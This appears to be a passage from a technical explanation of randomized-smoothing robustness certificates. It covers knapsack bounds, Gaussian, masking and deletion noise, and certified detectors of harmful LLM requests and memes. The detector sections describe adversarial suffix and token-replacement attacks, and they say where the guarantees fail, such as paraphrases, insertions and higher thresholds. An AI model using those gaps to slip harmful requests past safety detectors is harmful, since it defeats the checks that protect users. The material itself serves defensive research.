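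Packing items in increasing order of value per unit of weight minimizes the total value because any other packing can be improved. Suppose a packing uses some of an item with ratio $r'$ while leaving out part of an item with a lower ratio $r$. Replacing a small weight $\varepsilon$ of the first item with an equal weight of the second lowers the total value by $\varepsilon(r' - r)$.

Statisticians know this argument as the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933. The lemma applies to a test of whether $z$ came from $x$ or from $x_{adv}$. If $f(z)$ is the probability that the test returns $x$, then $p_A$ is the probability that it is right when $z$ came from $x$, and $g(x_{adv})$ is the probability that it is wrong when $z$ came from $x_{adv}$. For a given $p_A$, the test with the lowest $g(x_{adv})$ returns $x$ wherever the likelihood ratio $p(z|x_{adv})/p(z|x)$ is lowest.

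With discrete inputs, many noisy inputs can share one ratio, so a cut-off on the ratio may not give a total probability of exactly $p_A$. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) notes that the optimum may therefore need a fraction of the items at the cut-off, like the half of "bad" above. A model that can only answer yes or no must count each item fully or not at all, which leads to a 0-1 knapsack.

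Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the certificate for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, improving on the looser bounds of earlier work. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) extended it to other kinds of noise in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* and proved that the greedy packing is optimal. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (2020) writes the same problem as a linear programme. The name "fractional knapsack" came later, when Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used it in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, where they apply the certificate to programs that detect harmful requests.

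### Tight for an unknown model

The greedy packing is a function with average $p_A$ at $x$, and it reaches the bound at $x_{adv}$. The certificate is therefore tight in the sense that no method using only $p_A$ can prove a higher bound. A real model may be much more robust than the worst function with the same average.

Lee and colleagues measured this gap on handwritten digits with black and white pixels. Their certificate covered 92.1% of test images when the attacker could flip one pixel and 77.4% when the attacker could flip two. An exhaustive search over all such attacks showed that the smoothed model withstood them on 95.4% and 92.6% of images, respectively.

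Closing the gap requires knowing more about the model. Lee and colleagues give an example in which dynamic programming finds the exact worst case. The base model is a decision tree with yes-or-no features, each tested at most once in the whole tree, and the noise flips each feature with probability $\beta$. At node $v$, let $s$ be the child to which the original input leads and $o$ the other child. If $A_v(r)$ is the lowest probability of the correct answer below node $v$ after at most $r$ changes, then

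$$A_v(r) = \min\Big( \min_{0 \le k \le r} \big[(1-\beta)A_s(k) + \beta A_o(r-k)\big],\;\; \min_{0 \le k \le r-1} \big[\beta A_s(k) + (1-\beta)A_o(r-1-k)\big] \Big).$$

The second minimum covers attacks that change the feature at $v$, which uses one of the $r$ changes. The subtrees share no features, so the attacker can divide the remaining changes between them freely. On a set of molecules, the exact probability differed from the knapsack bound by 0.358 on average for one change and by 0.402 for two.

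For a large network, a defender can instead measure more averages. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) uses several noise distributions at certification time, and each rules out some of the worst-case functions. The knapsack then has several weight constraints, so sorting the items into a single list no longer solves it.

### The Gaussian formula

For images, the usual noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ on every pixel value. Let $\delta = x_{adv} - x$ and let $d$ be its ℓ2 length. The ratio of value to weight is

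$$\frac{p(z|x_{adv})}{p(z|x)} = \exp\Big(\frac{\delta \cdot (z-x)}{\sigma^2} - \frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

The ratio depends only on $t$, the distance the noise has moved the image in the direction of the attack. Sorting by ratio means sorting by $t$, so the packing takes every noisy image with $t$ below some cut-off.

When the noise starts from $x$, $t$ has mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The packed weight is therefore $p_A$ if the cut-off is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. When the noise starts from $x_{adv}$, $t$ has mean $d$, so the packed value is

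$$g(x_{adv}) \ge \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This bound is at least one half when $d \le \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, which gives the radius used earlier for decision stumps. For example, with $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$, the bound is 0.91 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1, and one half at 1.16.

The calculation doesn't depend on the attack's direction, so it covers every attack of the same length. The worst-case model is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the attack. Cohen and colleagues show that if the real model is linear, the certified radius equals the true distance to its boundary.

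The one-half threshold is stricter than necessary when there are more than two classes. If the runner-up class has probability $p_B$, the radius is $\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$. With $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.1$, that formula gives a radius of $0.77\sigma$, compared with $0.25\sigma$ from $p_A$ alone.

When $p_A$ is estimated from samples, the defender replaces it with a lower confidence bound. This is safe because the certified bound never falls as $p_A$ rises. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and a confidence level of 99.9%. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they certified 49% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 with a 50-layer network, taking 110 seconds per image. The same smoothed model had an ordinary accuracy of 67%.

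### Hiding words at random

Text is made of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a text of 20 tokens has about $10^{94}$ possible noisy versions, so no program could sort them one at a time.

Items with the same ratio are interchangeable, so the packing only needs the total weight at each ratio. If the noise acts on each token independently, tokens the attacker doesn't change contribute the same factor to both probabilities and cancel, so the ratio depends only on the $d$ changed tokens, however long the text is.

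The simplest case is masking, where the noise hides each token with probability $\beta$ behind a blank symbol. There are only two groups of noisy texts:

- If at least one changed position is visible, the text shows an original token that $x_{adv}$ doesn't contain. The attacked input could never produce it, so its value is 0. The total weight of this group is $1 - \beta^d$.
- If the noise hides all $d$ changed positions, both inputs produce the text with equal probability. Its ratio is 1, and the total weight of the group is $\beta^d$.

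The packing takes the worthless items first. Any remaining weight has to come from the other group, where each unit of weight adds one unit of value. Therefore

$$g(x_{adv}) \ge \max\big(0,\; p_A - (1 - \beta^d)\big).$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.9$, $p_A = 0.95$ and the threshold is 0.5. For five changed tokens, $\beta^5 = 0.590$ and the bound is 0.540. For six, $\beta^6 = 0.531$ and the bound is 0.481. The certified radius is therefore 5 tokens.

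Such heavy masking is realistic for some tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic, because a few words are often enough to reveal the topic. *MaskPure* (2024) lists results on this task for RanMASK, an earlier method that hides a fixed share of the words. With 90% of the words hidden, accuracy was 91.1%, and more than half the articles remained certifiably correct after five word changes. With 50% hidden, accuracy was 95.7%, but the guarantee for more than half the articles covered only one change.

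The ℓ1 radius for uniform noise quoted earlier follows from the same two groups. If the noise on each feature is uniform between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ and the attacker moves one feature by $r$, a share $r/(2\lambda)$ of the original noisy inputs becomes unreachable. The bound is then $p_A - r/(2\lambda)$, which stays above one half while $r$ is below $2\lambda(p_A - \tfrac12)$. Spreading the same total change over several features leaves more overlap, so moving a single feature is the strongest ℓ1 attack.

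### Replacing words at random

The noise can instead replace a token with a random one from the vocabulary $V$, as in the "good" and "bad" example. Each token stays the same with probability $1-\beta$ and becomes any given other token with probability $\alpha = \beta/(|V|-1)$.

At each changed position, the noisy text may show the original token, the attacker's token or neither. Let $i$ be the number of changed positions where it differs from the original and $j$ the number where it differs from the attacked text. Chen and colleagues show that the group $(i,j)$ has ratio and total weight

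$$\Big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta}\Big)^{j-i} \quad\text{and}\quad \binom{d}{i}\binom{i}{d-j}(|V|-2)^{\,i+j-d}\,\alpha^i(1-\beta)^{d-i}.$$

For five changed tokens there are 21 groups to sort, whatever the size of the vocabulary.

Lee and colleagues had used this kind of noise on ImageNet, treating each colour value of each pixel as a feature. They certified 53.8% of images against a change to any one value and 17.6% against changes to any seven, choosing the best noise level for each radius. They formed their groups by counting positions across the whole image. The calculation took about four days for each noise level and radius, but it has to be done only once because the result applies to every model and every image of that size.

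At equal $p_A$ and $\beta$, random replacement never gives a smaller certified radius than masking, because anyone can turn masked text into randomly replaced text without knowing the original. They fill each blank with a random token and replace each visible token with a random one with probability $\alpha/(1-\beta)$. The result has exactly the distribution of the replacement noise. Every model that reads replaced text therefore corresponds to a model that reads masked text, with the same averages at both $x$ and $x_{adv}$. The worst case for masking covers all of these models and possibly others, so it can't be higher than the worst case for replacement. The argument requires $\beta \le 1 - 1/|V|$, which excludes only extreme noise when the vocabulary is large.

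In the one-word example, masking with $\beta = 0.2$ would give a bound of 0.95 − 0.8 = 0.15, compared with 0.6 from replacement. But that example used a vocabulary of three words, and with 50,257 tokens the replacement bound falls to 0.150004. Chen and colleagues compared the two certificates at that vocabulary size in twelve settings, and the radius differed in only one.

In practice $p_A$ is rarely the same for masking and random replacement. A model may do better on masked text because the blanks show where words are missing, whereas with random replacement it must first work out which words are wrong.

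### Certifying detectors of harmful requests

Chen and colleagues certified safety detectors, which label a request to a language model as safe or unsafe. They built the detectors by instructing four language models to give a one-word verdict, and tested them on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public benchmark. After adding noise to a request, they had another language model try to restore the text, then ran the detector on the result.

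For each request they drew one million noisy copies and computed a lower bound on $p_A$ at 99% confidence. The confidence level applies to each request separately, so up to one bound in a hundred could be wrong. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. The next table gives the average certified radius in tokens when the attacker may replace tokens anywhere in the request and $\beta$ is 0.1.

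| Detector | Masking | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

These radii depend on an extremely low threshold. The smoothed detector calls a request unsafe if its average output is at least $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$, or about one noisy copy in 22,000. Chen and colleagues chose this value using harmless requests. If the detector flags none of 100,000 noisy copies of a request, the true fraction it would flag is below $4.6 \times 10^{-5}$ with 99% confidence. Because they tested the threshold on the same requests, the test doesn't show how often the detector would flag other harmless ones.

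They recomputed the radii for three of the detectors at higher thresholds. With masking, the average fell from 1.64 tokens to 0.89 at a threshold of 0.01, and to zero at 0.1 and 0.5. The average lower bound on $p_A$ was about 0.95, as in the worked example that gave a radius of 5, but $\beta$ was different. Even if the detector flags every noisy copy, masking with $\beta = 0.1$ guarantees a flag with probability at most $0.1^d$ after $d$ tokens change, which is 0.1 for one token and 0.01 for two.

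Heavier masking doesn't help here, because a harmful request often depends on two or three words. With Llama-3-8B, the average radius fell from 1.82 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 0.12 at $\beta = 0.9$. If the harmful meaning disappears when a particular set of $K$ tokens is hidden, the noise hides them all with probability $\beta^K$, so $p_A$ is at most $1 - \beta^K$. The masking bound is then at most $\beta^d - \beta^K$, which is positive only if $d$ is smaller than $K$.

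### The suffix setting

Many attacks add a string of tokens to the end of a request. To model them, Chen and colleagues added 20 copies of a padding string to the end of each request and applied noise only to the tokens after the tenth. With Llama-3-8B and $\beta = 0.25$, the average radius was 6.41 tokens for random replacement and 6.57 for masking. This radius counts replacements within the noisy region, so it does not guarantee robustness to an arbitrary six-token suffix added to the request.

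The noise level and the threshold largely determine these numbers. At $\beta = 0.25$, masking guarantees at most $0.25^7 = 0.000061$ for seven changes and $0.25^8 = 0.000015$ for eight. The threshold of 0.000046 lies between these two values, so no request can have a radius above 7. With a million samples and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, random replacement has the same limit.

| $\beta$ | Masking | Random replacement | Largest possible radius |
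|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.87 | 3.72 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 6.57 | 6.41 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 12.35 | 11.47 | 14 |

Raising $\beta$ to 1 makes the radius infinite, because the noise then destroys everything after the tenth token, so changes there cannot affect the output. This is a poor defence, since an added sentence such as "do not answer this" can legitimately turn a harmful request into a harmless one.

### From the detector to the language model's answer

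The certificate guarantees that the smoothed detector still flags a harmful request after any permitted set of token replacements. A system that refuses every request the detector flags will therefore refuse these altered requests too. The certificate does not cover what the language model would write if it received them. It also does not cover paraphrases that change more tokens than permitted, or insertions and deletions, which need a different kind of noise.

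The guarantee applies to the exact average over all noise, which a working system has to estimate. A system that checked only one noisy copy might have just a 0.0046% chance of flagging an altered request within the certified radius. To establish with 99% confidence that a harmless request is below the threshold, the system would have to check about 100,000 noisy copies without the detector flagging any.

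A certified verdict can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues estimated by hand that an average of 2.12 tokens can change before a request might lose its harmful meaning. When they used GPT-4o to restore masked text, the average certified radius for the Llama-3-8B detector rose to 2.76. They explain that GPT-4o can reconstruct a harmful-looking request from context after the critical words are gone, so the detector may keep flagging requests that are no longer harmful.

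The same mathematics could in principle certify the answers themselves. $f$ would be 1 if the language model's answer to the noisy request is safe and 0 otherwise, and $g$ would be the probability of a safe answer. A detector can use a tiny threshold because a few flagged copies are enough to block a request, but a useful guarantee about answers needs a probability close to 1. With masking at $\beta = 0.1$, changing a single token reduces the guaranteed probability of a safe answer to at most 10%.

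These low figures may reflect a loose certificate more than weak models, because there is a wide gap between the certificates and the results of Chen and colleagues' attacks on randomised defences.

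## What changes when the smoothed model gives yes-or-no answers, or when inputs change length or mix types?

Many classifiers and detectors output only 0 or 1, so they cannot match a worst-case packing that takes a fraction of an item. For such models, the 0-1 knapsack can give a higher bound.

### Whole noisy inputs only

Call the probability of a noisy input its clean mass when the noise starts from the original input, and its adversarial mass when the noise starts from the attacked one. Suppose there are three noisy inputs:

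| Noisy input | Clean mass | Adversarial mass | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Sampling has shown that the smoothed model's average on the original input is at least 0.6. The fractional packing takes all of A and a third of B, which gives a bound of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A yes-or-no model must accept all of B or none of it. The only sets with enough clean mass are A with B, A with C, and all three, and their adversarial masses are 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0. The bound is the smallest of these, 0.5, which certifies the input at a threshold of one half.

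The 0-1 bound is never lower than the fractional one, because every yes-or-no function is also a function with outputs from 0 to 1, and a minimum over fewer functions cannot be smaller. It is higher by at most the adversarial mass that the fractional packing left out of the split item, because including the whole item always produces an allowed set. Here that mass is two thirds of 0.3, and the bound rises by the full 0.2.

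The yes-or-no assumption has to hold for the whole pipeline after the noise is added. If a language model first restores the noisy text by sampling words at random, the detector may flag the same noisy text on one run and not on the next. Its average output for that text is then between 0 and 1, so only the fractional bound applies.

### A table of reachable masses

Chen and colleagues solve the 0-1 problem by dynamic programming. Let $A_i(w)$ be the lowest adversarial mass of any set of the first $i$ noisy inputs whose clean mass is exactly $w$. If input $i$ has clean mass $p_i$ and adversarial mass $a_i$, then

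$$A_i(w) = \min\big(A_{i-1}(w),\;\; a_i + A_{i-1}(w - p_i)\big),$$

starting from $A_0(0) = 0$. The table needs columns only for clean masses that some set can reach.

| Inputs considered | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | – | – | 0.2 | – | – | – |
| A, B | 0 | – | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.5 | – |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Input A alone and the pair B and C both have a clean mass of 0.5, so the table keeps whichever has the lower adversarial mass. The bound is the smallest entry in the last row among those with a clean mass of at least 0.6.

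The method takes $O(n|W|)$ time for $n$ noisy inputs and a set $W$ of reachable masses. This checks only one attacked input, so a full certificate must use the worst result over all permitted attacks. For random masking and replacement, all attacks on the same number of tokens are equivalent by symmetry.

The requirement has to be "at least 0.6" because 0.6 is only a lower confidence bound on the true average. No set in the example has a clean mass of exactly 0.6, so an exact requirement would have no solution. It can also give a false certificate. Suppose the model accepts A and B, so its true average is 0.8, and sampling gives a valid lower bound of 0.7. For a clean mass of exactly 0.7, the table gives 0.7 as the lowest possible average under attack, but this model's average under attack is 0.5.

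The fractional problem avoids this difficulty because scaling a function's outputs down until its clean average matches the lower bound also lowers its adversarial average. This scaling doesn't work for a yes-or-no function, because the scaled outputs would no longer be yes or no.

Both $n$ and $|W|$ can be exponentially large. Masking a text of 20 tokens gives about a million noisy texts, and random replacement gives far more. Each noisy text can double the number of reachable masses, as when the clean masses are in the proportions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method is not generally practical for language models. All the certificates they report, including the detector radii in the previous section, come from the fractional solver.

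For random replacement, not using the 0-1 solver made almost no difference. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, every noisy text other than the attacked text has an adversarial mass of at most 0.1/50,256, or about 0.000002. The attacked text is among the last items in the packing order, and a confidence bound from a million samples is never high enough for the packing to reach it. The 0-1 solver could therefore raise the bound by at most 0.000002, which is less than a twentieth of the detection threshold.

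### Putting the masses on a grid

A grid limits the number of columns, but the safe directions for rounding are the reverse of those for an attacker's budget, because the knapsack now has a minimum weight instead of a maximum. Clean masses round up and the requirement rounds down. If a set $S$ meets the true requirement $\underline{p}$, then for a grid step $\nu$

$$\sum_{i \in S} \Big\lceil \frac{p_i}{\nu} \Big\rceil \;\ge\; \sum_{i \in S} \frac{p_i}{\nu} \;\ge\; \frac{\underline{p}}{\nu} \;\ge\; \Big\lfloor \frac{\underline{p}}{\nu} \Big\rfloor.$$

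Every set allowed before rounding is still allowed, so the minimum after rounding cannot exceed the true minimum. The adversarial masses need no rounding because they are entries in the table, not column numbers.

With a step of 0.25, the three inputs count as 2, 2 and 1 steps, and the requirement of 2.4 steps rounds down to 2. Input A alone meets this requirement, so the bound is 0.2, lower than the fractional bound of 0.3. Rounding the requirement up to 3 is also safe, since any whole number that is at least 2.4 is at least 3, and it gives the exact answer of 0.5. A verifier can also compute the fractional bound and keep the larger bound.

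The grid becomes useless when there are very many tiny items, because each of them rounds up to a whole step. For the 20-token text with masking at $\beta = 0.1$, there are 21,700 ways to hide at least 15 tokens, and the resulting noisy texts have a total true probability of about $10^{-11}$. On a grid of 10,000 steps, however, any 10,000 of them count as a clean mass of 1. They can therefore meet any requirement in the table with almost no adversarial mass, so the bound is practically zero.

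To keep the total rounding error below 0.01 for a million items, the step would have to be about $10^{-8}$, and the full table would have about $10^{14}$ entries. It is more practical to treat only the few heaviest noisy inputs as whole items and allow fractions of the rest. This is sound because allowing fractions only adds functions to the worst-case search.

### Texts that change length

Masking and replacement compare two texts position by position, so one word inserted at the start can count as a change to the whole text. Edit distance is instead the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other.

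Random deletion suits this measure because two texts that are a few edits apart share a long common subsequence, meaning words that appear in both in the same order. Deleting all the other words from each leaves the same text. Earlier work by the same group deleted each word with a fixed probability $\psi$. If the smoothed model's average on the original text is $\mu$ and the attacker substitutes $r$ words, the bound is essentially $\mu - 1 + \psi^r$, the same as for masking.

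Even with $\mu = 1$, this bound falls below one half once $\psi^r$ does, so at a deletion rate of 90%, no text, however long, can have a certified radius above 6 edits. A higher rate raises this limit but leaves too little of a short text. Even at 90%, a 20-word review keeps only two words on average.

Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate depend on the number of words $n$:

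$$\psi(n) = \max\Big(\psi_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{n}\Big).$$

For long texts, about $k$ words remain on average, whatever the length. On IMDB, a collection of film reviews averaging 231 words, the settings are $\psi_{\min} = 0.9$ and $k = 23$. A 1,000-word review therefore has a deletion rate of 97.7%, which raises the limit from 6 edits to 29.

The difficulty is that inserting or deleting a word now changes the deletion rate for the whole text. Suppose the original text has $n$ words and rate $\psi$, the attacked text has $\bar n$ words and rate $\bar\psi$, and they share $N$ words. A pattern of deletions that keeps $i$ of the shared words and nothing else has clean and adversarial masses

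$$w_i = (1-\psi)^i\,\psi^{\,n-i}, \qquad v_i = (1-\bar\psi)^i\,\bar\psi^{\,\bar n-i}.$$

All patterns that keep $i$ words have the same two masses, so the certificate only has to choose how many of them the model gets right. Call that number $h_i$. The problem is a bounded knapsack, in which each kind of item is available in a limited quantity:

$$\min \sum_{i=0}^{N} v_i h_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i h_i \ge \mu - 1 + \psi^{\,n-N}, \qquad 0 \le h_i \le \binom{N}{i}.$$

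The requirement assumes the model is right on every pattern that keeps an unshared word. Those patterns have a total clean mass of $1 - \psi^{n-N}$ and may contribute nothing after the attack, so the shared patterns must supply the rest of $\mu$.

The ratio $v_i/w_i$ either rises or falls steadily with $i$, so the greedy solution starts at one end. It starts with the patterns that keep the fewest words if the attack shortens the text and lowers the deletion rate, and with those that keep the most if the attack lengthens the text and raises the rate. Huang and colleagues round down the number of patterns in the last group, so the packing stops just short of the requirement. No packing that meets the requirement can have a lower adversarial mass, so the bound is valid.

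Suppose a three-word text has a deletion rate of 0.5, and the attacker deletes one word, which lowers the rate to 0.4. Four patterns keep only shared words, each with a clean mass of 0.125. With $\mu = 0.9$, the model must be right on shared patterns with a total clean mass of at least 0.4, or 3.2 patterns. Their adversarial masses are 0.16 for keeping neither word, 0.24 for each pattern that keeps one, and 0.36 for keeping both. Rounding down to three patterns gives 0.64, and the fractional answer is 0.712. A yes-or-no model has to be right on all four, so the 0-1 bound is 1.

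The formula printed in the paper leaves the factor $\psi^{n-N}$ out of the clean masses and divides by it at the end. This loosens the bound to 0.32 in the example but keeps it valid. In a text of ordinary length, each pattern has so little mass that rounding hardly matters. For a fixed rate, Huang and colleagues say the loss is typically less than $10^{-7}$.

The bound depends only on the two lengths and the number of shared words. To check a radius of 6, the program therefore tries the 28 ways to divide six edits among insertions, deletions and substitutions, without listing the edited texts.

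### What adapting the rate gains

Huang and colleagues tested the method on Yelp reviews with five possible ratings, IMDB reviews, spam emails from SpamAssassin, and LUN, a dataset for detecting unreliable news. They drew 4,000 noisy copies of each text to certify it at 95% confidence. AdaptDel+ extends the method by using the training data to choose the number of remaining words separately for each range of text lengths. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, followed by the mean certified radius in word edits.

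| Dataset (average words) | No smoothing | Fixed rate, 90% | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (134) | 69.25 | 58.57 / 0.75 | 56.98 / 0.99 | 56.22 / 0.77 |
| IMDB (231) | 93.48 | 88.26 / 2.35 | 87.99 / 2.86 | 88.06 / 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin (228) | 98.02 | 97.81 / 5.03 | 97.73 / 6.25 | 96.93 / 12.35 |
| LUN (270) | 99.16 | 98.20 / 4.94 | 97.88 / 5.65 | 95.09 / 10.69 |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of "up to 30 orders of magnitude" in the median size of the certified region, which is the number of texts that the guarantee covers. This corresponds to only about five more word edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of texts by roughly the number of positions times the vocabulary size, or about six or seven orders of magnitude. The table shows gains of this size on SpamAssassin and LUN, but gains of at most about half an edit on Yelp and IMDB.

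Some of the improvement probably comes from deleting more words overall rather than from adapting to length. When Huang and colleagues raised AdaptDel's minimum deletion rate from 90% to 95%, its mean radius on SpamAssassin rose from 6.25 to 11.58 and its accuracy stayed at 97.7%. The fixed-rate method in the table deletes only 90% of words, which limits it to 6 edits. A fixed rate of 95% would raise that limit to 13 and might close much of the gap.

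The higher deletion rates also save time because the classifier processes shorter texts. AdaptDel+ took about 1.9 seconds to certify a SpamAssassin email, compared with 3.3 seconds for the fixed rate.

### Text and images together

A detector of harmful memes reads a caption and a picture, and an attacker can change both. Separate certificates for the caption and the picture do not cover an attack on both at once.

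Suppose the one-word review from the previous section, with the same noise, now comes with a picture, to which we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and the smoothed model's average is 0.97. The bound is 0.76 if the attacker only changes "good" to "bad", and 0.81 if the attacker only moves the picture by an ℓ2 distance of $\sigma$. Both bounds are above one half, but the best bound for the two changes together is 0.45.

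Applying the two certificates in sequence is sound but looser. Feeding the 0.76 from the text certificate into the Gaussian formula gives 0.38, and reversing the order gives 0.11.

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* finds the best joint bound for text and pictures. Each item is now a noisy text paired with a noisy picture, and its ratio of adversarial to clean mass is the text's ratio times the picture's. Separate cut-offs for text and picture cannot reproduce the order of these combined ratios, because a text with a high ratio can still come early if its picture has a very low ratio.

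There are infinitely many noisy pictures, so the method cannot sort the pairs in a list. It groups the texts by their ratio $\gamma$ and calculates what share of the noisy pictures falls below a joint cut-off $t$. Let $P(\gamma)$ and $\bar P(\gamma)$ be the clean and adversarial masses of each group of texts, and let $r$ be the distance the attacker moves the picture. The cut-off solves

$$\sum_\gamma P(\gamma)\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma} + \frac{r}{2\sigma}\Big) = p_A,$$

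and the bound is

$$\sum_\gamma \bar P(\gamma)\,\Phi\Big(\frac{\sigma}{r}\ln\frac{t}{\gamma} - \frac{r}{2\sigma}\Big).$$

With text alone, there may be no cut-off that gives exactly $p_A$, but the Gaussian noise smooths out the jumps between ratios, so exactly one cut-off works. A program finds this cut-off by bisection and keeps the lower end of the final interval. This packs slightly too little, so the numerical error can only lower the bound.

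The solution also packs every pair completely or not at all, so the worst-case function already outputs only 0 or 1. Knowing that the detector does the same therefore cannot raise the bound. This is also true of Gaussian smoothing for images alone.

### Certifying a detector of harmful memes

The main experiment used LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels a text and picture as safe or unsafe. The test set had 400 memes that the model labeled unsafe only when given the caption and picture together. The attacker could change the picture and append tokens to the caption. The method pads every text to the same length, so appending a token replaces a padding symbol. Padding does not help with a word inserted in the middle.

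The averages below cover about 100 memes for which at least one method gave a useful certificate. The hybrid picture radius allows for one appended token.

| Method | Picture radius (ℓ2) | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture noise only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text noise only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Hybrid | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The joint guarantee reduces either radius by only about 6%, but the two hybrid averages do not apply together to one attack that changes the picture by 3.76 and adds three tokens. With three appended tokens and a picture change of only 0.5, the method certified 38% of the memes at $\sigma = 0.5$. With five or more tokens, it certified almost none.

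These radii again depend on the low threshold of 0.000046 that Chen and colleagues used. With $\sigma = 1$, a detector that flags half of the noisy pictures has a certified radius of 3.91 at this threshold and zero at a threshold of 0.5.

The results are much weaker when the attacker can replace tokens anywhere in the caption. The mean text radius was 1.02 tokens with text noise only and 0.33 with the hybrid method. Noise over the whole caption destroys much of its meaning. With a replacement rate of 0.25 and no picture noise, the smoothed detector's accuracy was 32%, compared with 95% when the noise affected only the appended region.

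The paper also compares its method with MMCert, an earlier certificate that keeps a random part of the text and of the picture. It reports that MMCert could certify none of 100 memes when it kept half of each. But the average probability of an unsafe verdict was 0.12, so at least some memes were far above 0.000046. The comparison must have used a much higher threshold for MMCert, so it does not show which method is better at the same threshold.

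A full hybrid certificate took about 500 seconds per meme on an H100 GPU, compared with 156 seconds for picture noise only. Running LLaVA-Guard on 10,000 noisy copies at several text budgets took nearly all of this time, while solving for the cut-offs took less than a second.

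## What does more precision cost as the dimension grows?

The budget table has a row for each feature and a column for each grid step. Adding features adds both rows and columns, because the bound gives every feature a free step, and keeping the total of these steps small requires a finer grid. The work needed to fill the plain table therefore grows faster than the number of features, although some changes to the method avoid much of this growth.

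### Counting the operations

In the recursion with free steps, computing the entry for $a$ steps requires comparing $a$ ways to split them. A row of $P$ entries therefore takes $P(P+1)/2$ comparisons, and $d$ features take about $dP^2/2$. For 20 features and 60 steps, as in the digit experiments of Wang and colleagues, the total is about 35,000 comparisons.

A stump ensemble needs far fewer comparisons. Each feature's worst-case term is constant between thresholds, so the verifier only has to try the smallest number of steps that reaches each level. Extra steps would leave fewer for the other features without changing the term. A feature with $k$ thresholds has at most $k+1$ levels. With $T$ thresholds across all $d$ features, each column takes at most $T+d$ comparisons and the whole table takes at most $P(T+d)$, or 2,400 in the example if each feature has one threshold.

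Wang and colleagues state a running time of $O(Pd+T)$, which assumes constant time for each of the $Pd$ entries plus one pass through the thresholds. This is correct if the number of thresholds per feature is bounded, because $T$ is then at most a constant multiple of $d$. It is too low for the direct recursion, which takes $P(T+d)$ steps, when many stumps share a few features. With 500 stumps on 8 features and $P=250$, $P(T+d)$ is 127,000 and $Pd+T$ is 2,500. With 20 stumps on 784 pixels and $P=60$, the two are nearly equal, at 48,240 and 47,060.

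### How many steps a given accuracy takes

The error bracket says that the bound is never below the true worst case for an attacker with budget $(P+d-1)\nu$. If the real budget $\epsilon$ is exactly $P$ steps, the larger one is $\epsilon\,(1 + (d-1)/P)$. To keep the relative slack at $\eta$, the verifier needs

$$P = \frac{d-1}{\eta}, \qquad \nu = \frac{\epsilon}{P}.$$

The next table gives the cost for $\eta = 1\%$ when each feature has one threshold.

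| Active features | Steps | Comparisons, every split | Comparisons, one per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,900 | 34 million | 76,000 |
| 784 | 78,300 | 2.4 trillion | 123 million |

At a billion comparisons per second, the larger problem takes 40 minutes if the verifier tries every split, and an eighth of a second if it tries one split per level. Halving the slack quadruples the first running time and doubles the second.

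Only features that can change the score count towards $d$, because the recursion adds a constant for the others. A feature doesn't count if its nearest threshold is further away than the whole budget. A model that tests only 20 of an image's 784 pixels needs 1,900 steps rather than 78,300.

The slack can be smaller still, because free steps matter only on the features that the worst attack changes. If that attack changes $k$ features, the larger budget is $(P+k-1)\nu$. For example, if all 784 pixels are active but lowering any term uses at least 5% of the budget, the attacker can change at most 20 pixels, and 1,900 steps are again enough to keep the slack within 1%.

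Even this rule can require more precision than a dataset needs. On the Fashion-MNIST shoes, Wang and colleagues used a budget of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, so $P = 20$. With up to 20 active features, the bracket allows for an attacker with almost twice the budget. Yet the table's verified error was only 0.1 percentage points above the exact error.

It is therefore sensible to start with a coarse grid and halve the step until the bound is positive. Halving never loosens the bound, and when the work is proportional to $P$, all the earlier tables together take less work than the last one. The verifier can also stop if the allocation that produces a negative bound fits within the real budget, because that allocation is a successful attack.

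### Other norms and decimal places

For other finite norms the columns count p-th powers, so a slack of $\eta$ in the budget itself requires

$$P = \frac{d-1}{(1+\eta)^p - 1} \approx \frac{d-1}{p\,\eta}.$$

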